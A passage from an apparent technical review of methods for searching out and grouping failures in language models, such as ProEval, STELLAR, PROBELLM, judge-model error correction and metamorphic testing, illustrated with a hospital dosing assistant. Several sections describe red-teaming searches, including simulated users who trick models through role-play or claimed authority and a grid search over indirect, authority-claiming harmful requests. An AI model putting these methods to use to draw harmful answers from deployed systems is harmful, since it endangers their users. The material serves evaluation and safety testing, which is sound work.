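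A Gaussian process is a statistical method for estimating many unknown values from a few known ones. For each untested question, it gives a mean, which is the best estimate of the failure score, and a standard deviation, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. These depend on the covariance between questions, which measures how much their scores rise and fall together. Huang and colleagues can calculate covariance from other models' results. If the models that get one question wrong usually get another wrong too, the covariance is positive, and a failure on the first raises the estimate for the second. When no other model has answered a question, they calculate it from text embeddings instead, so that questions with similar text have a high covariance.

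Suppose the tester runs question A and observes the score y. The estimates for an untested question B change as follows, where c is the covariance between A and B, v is the variance of A (its standard deviation squared) and n is the noise in a single test:

new mean of B = old mean of B + c ÷ (v + n) × (y − old mean of A)

new variance of B = old variance of B − c² ÷ (v + n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that questions A and B both start with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4), and that their covariance is 0.12 and the noise is 0.04. If the model gets A wrong, y is 1, and the mean for B rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. B's variance falls to 0.16 − 0.072 = 0.088, a standard deviation of about 0.3. A third question, C, that has no covariance with A keeps its mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.4.

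ProEval uses these estimates to draw a predicted failure region. A question belongs to it if

mean + β × standard deviation ≥ λ

where λ is the failure score that the tester cares about and β sets how much uncertainty counts in a question's favour. Within the region, ProEval picks the question with the highest variance, because a question whose result is almost certain has little to teach. In the example, let λ be 0.5. If β is 0, B is in the region (0.68) and C is not (0.2), so the tester runs B. If β is 1, C enters the region too, since 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the tester runs C because it is the more uncertain of the two. A low β therefore keeps the search near known failures, and a high β sends it into unfamiliar territory.

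The method described so far only selects from existing questions. To create new ones, ProEval gives a language model the highest-ranked questions as examples and tells it to work out what they have in common and write a harder one. The new questions tend to copy the examples' subject as well as their difficulty, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. Another version of ProEval therefore chooses a topic separately and tells the model to apply the pattern of failure to that topic. It favours topics that have produced many failures, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A hospital that found unit mistakes in a model's answers about one antibiotic might use the same idea to look for them in questions about blood thinners.

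Huang and colleagues tested this on two kinds of question. One imitated StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The other imitated GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The newer Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions to test Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 100 tests per run. They also scored the questions for variety, based on how evenly they covered different topics and how much their embeddings differed, and no method scored above 0.75.

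| Source of the questions | Failures, StrategyQA type | Variety | Failures, mathematics | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, chosen at random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Existing questions, chosen by prediction | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New questions without guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New questions from random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| New questions from predicted failures | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
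| Predicted failures carried to new topics | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

The best evidence for the predictions is a comparison of new questions based on random examples with new questions based on predicted failures. The question-writing model got the same instructions in both cases, and only the choice of examples differed. Choosing examples by prediction raised the discovery rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on one kind of question and from 6.3% to 27.7% on the other.

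Guidance did not always help. On the StrategyQA type, the target model failed more often on questions written without any guidance (30.3%) than on those that carried predicted failures to new topics (26.0%), although Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat unguided generation. A version with embeddings tuned on other models' results reached only 33.0%. The 30.3% rate is surprisingly high, because Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, failed on only 20.5% of unguided questions from the same generator, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 15.1% of those written by GPT-5. The unguided questions also had the most similar embeddings of any set, so the generator, Gemini 3 Pro, may have found one hard type of question and repeated it.

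The advantage of guided questions was clearer on GPT-5, a stronger target. It failed 5.1% of the unguided StrategyQA-type questions and 15.4% to 18.9% of the guided ones. In mathematics, it failed 3.2% of the unguided questions and 15.3% to 20.5% of the guided ones. A good search is most useful on strong models, because a tester who picks questions at random will see few failures. In the mathematics tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the guided methods needed fewer than eight questions on average to find their first failure, while the random ones needed 11 to 27.

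The results also depend on the model that writes the questions. On the StrategyQA type, the version that changes topics had a discovery rate of 41.5% when GPT-5 wrote the questions and 26.3% when Gemma 3 27B did. Because the question-writing model also supplies the answers, some apparent failures may be its mistakes. The next section discusses this problem.

A hospital that wanted to use ProEval would need results from other models on similar questions. It may have few, and would then have to rely on embeddings. Embeddings work reasonably well for general-knowledge questions, but they handle numbers poorly, which would be a serious drawback for questions about doses.

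### Many failures or varied failures

A search that only maximises failures will keep returning to the first weakness it finds, as happened with the "invisible" questions. Most of those repeats tell a tester little about where the risk lies. A hundred failing questions about one drug for newborns may all fall in the same region, while ten failures on ten different drugs may fall in ten. Repeats still have some value because they show that a failure is not a fluke and give developers more examples to work with.

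The later paper by Sorokin and colleagues measured the drawbacks of seeking variety. The new search rewards distance from earlier failures and also replaces its least useful tests in each round. One version picks the replacements at random, and the other picks distant ones, as adaptive random testing does.

To compare the methods, the researchers pooled all the failures and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then drew the same number of failures from each method and counted how many clusters appeared in each sample. The safety tests of GPT-4o show the trade-off clearly.

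| Method | Failures found in two hours | Clusters reached by equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Original STELLAR | 216 | 58% |
| Varied search, random replacements | 96 | 74% |
| Varied search, distant replacements | 114 | 69% |
| Random search | 77 | 76% |

In equal-sized samples of failures, the original STELLAR search reached an average of 72% of the clusters across the study's five systems, the two varied searches 77% and 78%, and random search 78%. Random search matched the better varied search on this measure, but the varied searches are still useful because they usually find more failures in the same time. Using equal samples also understates the range of failures a tester would get from the original search, since the tester would keep all 216 failures rather than a sample.

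More variety did not always mean fewer failures. In ProEval's mathematics tests, carrying failures over to new topics produced a higher discovery rate than staying close to the examples (31.3% against 27.7%), with the same score for variety. On the StrategyQA type, changing the topic produced a much lower discovery rate than staying close. Changing the topic probably does little to lower the rate when the difficulty lies in a problem's structure, which is the same whether the problem is about apples or rock climbing. It may lower the rate more when the difficulty comes from what the model knows about a subject.

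The right balance between variety and focus depends on what the tester wants. Someone exploring a new clinical assistant should favour variety, at least at first, because the later ranking can't include regions the search never entered. Someone checking whether a known fault is gone should concentrate on that fault. A tester can also alternate between the two, as PROBELLM does, or fill in a grid of features cell by cell. Both methods also help to group the failures.

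### Keeping the questions realistic

A search for failures can drift towards requests that no user would make. STELLAR limits this with rules and example dialogues, and BMW's experts based some of its style features on real users' requests. *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts from texts that people have written in the field where the model will be used. Its sources include medical conversations, Pile of Law (a large collection of legal documents), news articles, Reddit discussions, encyclopedia entries and teacher-student conversations. It has no collection for finance.

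A language model reads a short text from one of these collections, together with a list of possible harms, and writes a scenario that gives the background, what the user wants, and why it might be risky. As a hypothetical example, a conversation about insomnia might lead to a scenario in which a woman has run out of sleeping tablets and wants to know whether she can take her husband's, with the risk that a model's answer encourages her to share a prescription. The researchers generated 1,000 questions in each of six fields and removed faulty ones by hand, which left 5,966.

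A simulated user then puts the question to the target model, and another model decides whether the answer is harmful. Seven models, most of them small or now old, answered ordinary versions of the questions. On average they gave harmful answers to 28.2% of the legal questions, 19.8% of those based on news, 12.8% of the medical ones and 9.0% of those based on encyclopedia entries. Harm here includes misinformation, bias and help with malicious acts, so the medical figure is not a rate of clinical errors.

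The questions are not a fair sample of actual use, although drawing on real texts makes their subjects realistic. The percentages therefore show how often this method finds failures, not how often models fail in deployment. The model that writes the scenarios is given a list of harms, which pushes it towards risky situations. People may also type to a chatbot differently from how they talk to a doctor. And because each field supplied about 1,000 questions, the results don't show how often each kind of question comes up in a particular hospital.

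Liu and colleagues also varied the simulated user. The average share of harmful answers was 16.6% for ordinary users and 12.7% when the prompt included a reminder to behave responsibly. Random typing errors, synonyms and missing words raised it slightly, to 17.8%, although for one small model, Vicuna-7B, it rose from 17.9% to 23.6%. When the user tried to trick the model, for example by asking it to play a role or by claiming special authority, the average share rose to 55.0%.

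Testers have to decide whom they are simulating before they generate any inputs. Some people will try to deceive a bank's public chatbot, so its tests should include deliberate attacks. Nurses have little reason to attack a dosing assistant and are more likely to omit a patient's weight, misspell a drug or enter the wrong unit. Random typing errors reproduce only some of these mistakes, because a tester has to know how the ward works to guess which details a hurried nurse will leave out.

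## How an answer is judged to be a failure

A newly generated question has no verified answer unless somebody supplies one, so testers have to choose an oracle, or method of judging answers, before they can count failures. Every kind of oracle misses some failures, and most also flag some acceptable answers.

### Known answers and rules

The simplest way to detect a failure is to compare the assistant's answer with a verified one. If a pharmacist has worked out that a 10 kg child needs 150 mg of a drug, a program can check whether the assistant gave the same number. This works for calculations and multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't check the rest of the reply, so it would miss the omission of a necessary warning. The stored answer can also be wrong, as some of the reference solutions in HumanEval were.

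Changing a question may change its correct answer. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built DAS, an automated audit that alters medical exam questions and updates the answers to match. One alteration inserts an impossible measurement, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and adds the option "There is false/impossible information in the text", which becomes the correct answer. Two physicians checked 100 questions for each of three kinds of alteration and judged 97%, 96% and 86% valid. The 86% was for adding wrong options, so some apparent failures on those questions may be faults in the test.

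A rule checks one property of every answer, for example that a dose never exceeds the legal maximum. Rules take little effort to apply and are easy to inspect, but they catch only the failures their writers thought of. They can also misjudge answers, as can happen with a common rule in safety testing that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reply that this rule counts as harmful, in which a model answered a request for fake news with a joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false.

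### Comparing answers to related questions

When nobody knows the right answer, testers can still check whether two answers are consistent. In metamorphic testing, they change a question in a way that should have a predictable effect and compare the answers before and after. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives the form of a relation in which the output should not fall:

answer to the changed question ≥ answer to the original question − tolerance

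Suppose a tester asks for the dose of a drug for a 10 kg child and then for a 12 kg child who is otherwise identical. The two answers should satisfy a simple relation, which is that the second dose is not lower than the first. If the assistant answers 150 mg and then 120 mg, and the tolerance for rounding is 5 mg, the pair fails because the second dose is below 145 mg. At least one answer must be wrong, though the test does not show which. Other relations might require the same dose when the weight is given in pounds instead of kilograms, or no higher dose when the kidneys that clear the drug work less well.

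This method needs no labelled answers, so testers can apply it to a great many questions. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) applied 36 relations to three language models on four benchmarks. The method's main weakness is that it misses consistent errors. For example, an assistant passes if it gives both children ten times the right dose (1,500 mg and 1,800 mg), because the two doses still have the expected relation to each other.

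The relation may also be wrong. To test for bias, Pan and colleagues changed details such as a patient's ethnicity, income or housing and recorded a failure if the model's recommendation changed. They gave the model each version five times and compared the most common answers, which reduces the effect of random variation. But a doctor might have good reason to change a discharge plan for a patient with nowhere to live, so a changed recommendation does not always show bias.

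### Experts and rubrics

Experts can judge a whole reply, including what it leaves out. To make their judgements repeatable, they often write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must do or avoid. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health conversations, using criteria such as referring the patient to an emergency department.

Pan and colleagues used part of HealthBench, removing subjective criteria such as conciseness. A language model, GPT-4.1, applied the remaining criteria and agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 items (95.9%). In HealthBench's original validation, the same model agreed with physicians much less closely. The two studies measured agreement differently, but clear yes-or-no criteria probably made the task easier.

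Experts are slow and expensive, and they miss things too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, but only eight conversations were flagged by both.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most large searches use a judge model, a language model that acts as the oracle. It can read free text and grade thousands of answers overnight. Two numbers describe its errors: sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable answers it passes.

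Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of requests, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.7% of the answers, more than three times the true failure rate, and only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are correct. Acceptable answers are so common that the 5% the judge wrongly flags outnumber all the failures. The same judge's flags would be correct more often in a search that finds many failures. If 40% of the answers were failures, 92% of its flags would be correct.

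Testers can correct the total if they know the judge's error rates. The formula comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the share of answers the judge flagged minus the share it would flag if every answer were acceptable. The denominator is the judge's chance of flagging a failure minus its chance of flagging an acceptable answer. In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, which matches the true failure rate of 2%. The correction does not identify which of the 670 flagged answers are real failures, so someone still has to review them.

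The correction is also sensitive to small errors in specificity when failures are rare. Assuming a specificity of 94% would give a corrected rate of 0.8%, while assuming 96% would give 3.1%. Estimating specificity from 200 acceptable answers typically leaves an error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is too large here. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case from film recommendations, in which specificity was estimated from three labelled examples and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

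The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's errors differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers but somewhat better on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimate ranged from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

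### How well testers have checked their judges

Sorokin and colleagues compared several possible judges for STELLAR with human labels and chose GPT-4o-mini, partly for its speed. On 1,000 labelled answers about safety, its F1 score was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are real failures with the share of real failures that are flagged. It ignores correctly passed answers, so it is not enough on its own to correct STELLAR's failure counts.

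For the navigation tests, ten people at BMW rated 30 replies, and the judge's F1 score against their majority verdict was 0.71. The raters disagreed with each other, particularly about whether a reply was direct enough, where their kappa was 0.43 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In the safety tests, GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and gave the final verdict. A search that keeps the answers with the worst scores will also keep acceptable answers that the judge wrongly scores as unsafe. The judge may therefore be less accurate on the answers a search collects than on ordinary samples. In a related result, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that did well on ordinary harmful content became unreliable on answers produced by attacks.

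ProEval's weak point is the answers that the question-writing model, Gemini 3 Pro, supplies. Four of the researchers checked them by solving 80 generated questions, and found that 90% were right. On the eight questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, the target model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same wrong answer five times, a different wrong answer twice, and the right answer with faulty reasoning once. The five shared errors counted as passes, so the test missed five failures and wrongly recorded at most one.

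Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rates are at least as high as the ones they measured. The sample supports this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although eight errors is a small number. They argue more generally that a weaker model will probably fail where a stronger one has failed. That reasoning doesn't cover their tests of GPT-5, because GPT-5 may be marked as failing when it answers correctly and Gemini 3 Pro is wrong. If a tenth of the stored answers were wrong and GPT-5 got all those questions right, a worst case that nobody has ruled out, false failures would make up more than half of the 15.4% to 18.9% recorded on guided StrategyQA-type questions.

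DAS's privacy judge, GPT-4o, matched two physicians' agreed verdicts on 93.0% of 200 answers. A simple program that looked for patterns and terms on a list matched them on 81%. Pan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.952 as evidence that the judge is reliable, but that figure measures agreement between the two physicians, who disagreed on four answers.

DAS's detector of false medical claims was weaker. On 260 answers, about half of them faulty, it was right 81.9% of the time. It caught 83.2% of the faulty answers, and 79.8% of the answers it flagged were faulty, which implies a specificity of roughly 80%. If a hospital used it to monitor an assistant that failed on 2% of requests, it would flag about 21% of all answers, and only about 8% of those would be faulty. Pan and colleagues used it on prompts chosen to provoke errors, where failures are much more common, and applied the Rogan-Gladen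 correction. The acceptable answers in their check were near-ideal, so the detector may raise more false alarms on answers that are merely adequate.

### Comparing success rates between studies

Studies of deliberate attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often measure different things. They re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and succeeded if the most promising answer was harmful, while the second had only its final answer judged. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat, harmful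 questions without using any attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the questions.

The requests used to test a model may not be harmful. A published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead a model to break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

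A judge can also make one system look less safe than another when both fail equally often, even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of each system's answers. If the judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable answers, the measured failure rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second system, the measured rate is 46%.

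Wan and colleagues tested how much the failure rate depends on the judge by giving the same 1,040 answers from two models to eight automated judges taken from published studies. A human reviewer found failure rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The rate also depended on the cutoff. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and its failure rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as failures, but 1.3% when only 5s did. Of 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

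For the same reasons, the discovery rates of STELLAR and ProEval do not show which search method is better. Comparisons within one study are safer if the methods get the same number of attempts and failure is defined the same way for each, but the judge's accuracy still needs checking for each system.

### False regions and hidden ones

Judges' errors can also cluster on particular kinds of request. Two of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested gave opposite results on which model was safer. One missed 16 of the 26 failures the human reviewer found in Llama 3's answers, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. The other flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the reviewer considered acceptable. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, and the judge flagged them because it was given only the reply. A tester using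 the first judge would overlook a real failure region in misinformation requests, and one using the second would report a false one in weapons requests.

A rubric can hide a region of failures even when the judge detects them. The coffee brand's judge could grade only how well the assistant understood the customer, matched the brand's tone and personalised its service. Zhang and colleagues found 114 notes in which the judge described a fault with the customer's basket or order confirmation, and it had filed 113 of them under tone. The system's final pass-or-fail check ignored these grades and failed none of 100 conversations in which human review had confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help when the check flags nothing. Some of the orders could have been dangerous. For example, one customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm a basket that already contained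 dairy.

The hospital's dosing assistant shows how much this matters for ranking risks. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on most questions, but often marks correct doses in micrograms as errors. Suppose it also makes the same mistakes as the assistant about how kidney disease changes a child's dose, and so catches only 10% of those failures. The last column uses the 90% and 95% figures for every region.

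| Region | True failure rate | Flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine adult questions | 2% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Doses in micrograms (specificity 70%) | 2% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| Children with kidney disease (sensitivity 10%) | 40% | 7.0% | 2.4% |

The most dangerous region looks almost as safe as the routine questions, and the correction does not reveal the danger. A second judge may not help if it has the same gap in its knowledge. Reviewing only the flagged answers would expose the false alarms about micrograms but not most of the missed failures in answers about kidney disease. Clinicians also need to read some of the answers that the judge passed in each region. They would have to read about 500 passed answers to routine adult questions to find one missed failure, but ten passed answers to questions about children with kidney disease would contain about four.

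## How failing inputs are grouped into regions

Confirmed failures give testers a list of questions that the target model got wrong. To act on this list, a hospital needs a description of the kind of question the model gets wrong, such as "doses for children with kidney disease", and a rough idea of which questions fall outside it. The first methods for producing such descriptions came from testing ordinary programs, which can process thousands of inputs with little computation.

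### Finding the edge of a numerical region

*Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how to search outwards from a single failing numeric input to find the edge of the region where the program fails. The tester picks a direction and a step length, and the search steps that way until an input passes, which means it has crossed the edge. The search then halves the step and turns back. When it reaches a failing input again, it halves the step once more and turns outwards.

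Suppose a program fails on every whole number from 20 to 51, but the tester knows only that it fails on 30. Starting with a step of 16, the tester tries 46 (fails), 62 (passes), 54 (passes), 50 (fails), 52 (passes) and 51 (fails). These six tests locate the upper edge, and a similar search downwards would find the lower edge.

If the program takes two or more numbers, the search has to walk in many directions. One version uses fixed directions, such as straight along each axis. Another chooses each new direction to be far from the earlier ones, much as adaptive random testing does with inputs. The search then takes the region to be the smallest shape without dents that contains all the edge points.

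The researchers tested this in 504 simulated settings and on six numerical programs with inserted faults. In the simulations, the shape covered less of the true region as the number of inputs rose from two to four and as the region became thinner. For the thinnest regions, which were 100 times as long as they were wide, the versions with fixed directions covered between less than a tenth of the region and all of it, depending on how the region was tilted. On the six programs, coverage was mostly close to 100% when the search collected enough edge points. On one program, the search found 5,000 edge points in about 0.6 seconds, so it was practical to collect many.

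The method assumes a single region with no dents. If the region has a dent, the shape also includes inputs that pass. If there are two regions, the tester needs a failing input from each.

A tester could change a patient's weight or age step by step in the same way, to learn whether a dosing assistant starts making errors below 20 kg or only below 10 kg. But each step would need several runs. If the assistant fails 40% of the time inside the region, a single run there passes 60% of the time, and the search would often turn back too early.

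### Patterns and decision trees

A tester can explore variations of a sentence by replacing its parts, even though sentences don't lie in a continuous space. *Abstracting Failure-Inducing Inputs* (Gopinath, Kampmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in DDSET, an algorithm that turns one failing input into a pattern. Its running example is a calculator program that fails on `1 + ((2 * 3 / 4))`. The cause could be the addition, the division, the brackets or some combination.

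DDSET needs a grammar, a set of rules that defines valid inputs and names their parts, such as "number" or "expression". It first shortens the failing input as far as it can while still making the program fail, which leaves ((4)). It then replaces each part with random alternatives of the same type. The program still fails on ((1)) and ((5 + 6)) but handles inputs without double brackets correctly, so the failure depends on the double brackets and not on the expression inside them. The resulting pattern is ((expression)), meaning any expression in double brackets.

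Some parts of a failing input can be changed separately but not together. One failure in a JavaScript compiler required the same name in two of three places. The failure still occurred when any one of the names was changed, but not when all three were changed to different names. DDSET therefore checks each replaceable part again while varying the others. It also searches for repeated names that it can change only by giving them all the same new name.

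The pattern is an approximation, because DDSET tries a limited number of replacements and may miss the rare one that would have passed. Finding the pattern can also take many tests. *simple ddset* (2020), a blog post about the algorithm, reports 10,340 runs to generalise one short JavaScript failure.

DDSET also requires a program that gives the same result every time, since it treats part of an input as irrelevant only if the program still fails with every replacement for that part. In a region where a language model fails 90% of the time, it would fail on all of ten replacements only 35% of the time, so DDSET would usually wrongly conclude that the part mattered. A version for language models would have to compare failure rates instead.

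*When Does My Program Do This?* (Kampmann, Havrikov et al., 2020) instead uses a tool called Alhazen, which learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about an input that ends in a prediction of whether the program will fail. In one example, a program correctly calculates the square root of 4 but hangs on the square root of −900. From these two inputs, Alhazen learns a tree that predicts the program will fail whenever the number is −445.5 or less.

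Alhazen then generates inputs to test the guess. It takes the conditions along each path through the tree and reverses them in every combination, so a path with two conditions gives four kinds of test. One test here, the cosine of −446.5, passes, which shows that the guess was wrong. After 29 rounds of testing and relearning, the tree has two conditions: the function is a square root, and the number is 0 or less. Alhazen also found that NetHack, an adventure game with about 240,000 lines of code, crashed whenever a line in its settings file had more than 619 characters.

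Kampmann and colleagues tested Alhazen on 25 bugs. Its trees correctly classified 92% of inputs that it had not used for learning. When Alhazen used the trees to write new inputs that should fail, an average of 68.5% did. For three bugs, it produced no new failures. One of these bugs, in the text-search program grep, occurred only when the search pattern matched an empty line in the input. Alhazen's features described the line and the pattern separately but not whether they matched, so no tree could represent the real condition.

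Alhazen doesn't use a program's code, and Kampmann and colleagues suggest that this makes it especially useful for neural networks, which have no faulty line of code to find. It does need a description of the possible inputs, which *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (2025) considers a disadvantage of both Alhazen and Avicenna, a similar tool that describes failures with more elaborate conditions. For a dosing assistant, a list of features such as age band and kidney function would be enough. The tree might then split on whether the patient is a child and, if so, on whether the child's kidney function is reduced. If kidney function were not on the list, the tree would have to rely on the child's age.

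### PROBELLM's broad and local search

Testers often do not know in advance which features matter. PROBELLM, the search by Huang and colleagues that alternates between variety and focus, collects failures before looking for groups among them. It starts with benchmark questions and has a language model write new ones. This model can search the web and run Python code to work out the correct answers.

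Broad search looks for failures on new topics. PROBELLM groups the questions it has already tried by their embeddings, shows the question-writing model a typical question from each group, and asks it for a question on a different topic. Local search changes a detail of a single question, such as a name or a quantity, to test whether the target model fails on similar questions too.

Each new question grows out of an earlier one, so the questions form branches. To decide which branch to extend, PROBELLM uses an upper-confidence rule, a standard way of dividing a limited number of trials between options that have done well and options that have hardly been tried. Every branch gets a score:

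score = f ÷ n + β × √(ln N ÷ n)

Here n is the number of tests on the branch, f is the number of failures among them, N is the number of tests on the parent branch, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the branch's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus, scaled by β, that shrinks as the branch gets more tests.

Suppose the parent has had 20 tests, branch A has had ten with six failures, and branch B has had two with one failure. If β is 0.5, A scores 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87 and B scores 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11, so the search extends B even though its failure rate is lower. If β is 0.1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.62, so the search extends A. PROBELLM uses the same rule to choose between broad and local search.

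Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them small or now old. For each model, they ran 100 tests starting from each of five benchmarks:

- MMLU, on general knowledge
- SuperGLUE, on understanding language
- MBPP, on short Python programs
- HellaSwag, on everyday situations
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions

GPT-5.2 wrote the questions for less than 10 cents each. The target models' error rates ranged from 31% (GPT-oss-20b on questions that started from SuperGLUE) to 90% (Llama 3.1 8B on questions that started from MBPP). These are discovery rates, and the upper-confidence rule raises them by sending the search back to branches where the model has failed. In a separate comparison of OpenAI's models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for the much stronger GPT-5.2.

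### From failures to described clusters

PROBELLM uses GPT-5.2 to compare each wrong answer with the correct one and describe the error. It adds this description to the question and computes one embedding for the combined text, so that failures are close together if both their subjects and their errors are similar. Embeddings of the questions alone would group failures by subject. Two questions about the same antibiotic would end up together even if the target model misread the unit in one and did not account for the patient's kidney function in the other.

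The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups failures into a cluster wherever many of their embeddings lie close together. It leaves the remaining failures unclustered.

Finally, a language model writes a description of each cluster. It receives a few failures from the centre, which show what the cluster has in common, and some from the edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly, to show where the region stops. For the dosing assistant, PROBELLM might pair a wrong answer about a child with moderately reduced kidney function with a correct answer about the same drug for a child with healthy kidneys. Without such pairs, the language model might describe the region as "children's doses", which is too broad.

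One published description concerns database design. The target model was asked to design a library's records so that no fact appeared twice. It created a separate table of authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so correcting a name in one table would leave the old name in the other. According to the description, the model copied common designs without checking them against the rules, but this explanation is a language model's guess.

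Huang and colleagues compared the clusters with those they got from the static benchmarks' own questions, and give counts for four of the models.

| Target model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from PROBELLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

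They conclude that PROBELLM finds more kinds of failure and separates them more finely. The search method may account for part of the difference. Local search writes several versions of the same question, so their embeddings will be close together regardless of why the target model failed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets contain almost the same number of clustered failures, about 240 each, but PROBELLM's form 19 groups while the other set's form four. Some of the 19 groups could reflect real weaknesses, but others could contain only variations of one question.

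The researchers also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 12 models. They take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways. But more failures also give the algorithm more points to group, which could produce more clusters even if the failures were no more varied.

Many failures did not fit into any cluster. Huang and colleagues report the share for five of the 12 models, ranging from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Llama 3.1 8B, PROBELLM left 37% of failures unclustered, while two earlier search methods left 61% and 77%. An unclustered failure may be an isolated error, or it may be the only example from a region that the search barely explored. A hospital should not discard it just because it has no neighbours. If the error could seriously harm a patient, a local search around that question would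 be worthwhile.

### Dividing the inputs into a grid

PROBELLM's regions depend on which failures the search finds. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the inputs into cells before the search begins. It describes each harmful request with two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how indirectly the user makes the request and one for how much authority the user claims. Splitting each scale into 25 intervals gives a grid of 625 cells.

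The search starts with 100 requests and then makes 15,000 more. Each time, it picks a request from the grid, changes it and sends the new version to the target model. A language model rates the new request on the two scales to find its cell. Two judge models then score the answer from 0 to 1 in each of ten categories of harm, and the request's score is the highest of these. The new request goes into the cell if the cell is empty or holds a request with a lower score. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as failing if its score is above 0.5.

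| Target model | Failing cells | Tested cells with no failure found | Empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 370 | 24 | 231 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 146 | 81 | 398 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 452 | 173 |

Nearly every cell the search reached on Llama 3 8B contained a failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, failing and passing cells were mixed together, and a small change in a request could switch the model between passing and failing. On GPT-5 Mini, no answer scored above 0.5.

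Empty cells are untested, so they aren't evidence that the model is safe. The search reached only 36% of the grid on GPT-OSS-20B, so most of that map gives no information about the model. Munshi and colleagues describe the part of the map with very indirect requests as "largely unexplored or safe", which combines two different findings. Another search method, PAIR, reached 395 cells on the same model with the same number of tests, so the gaps come at least partly from the search. A map that colours empty cells the same as tested ones will make the model look safer than the tests have shown.

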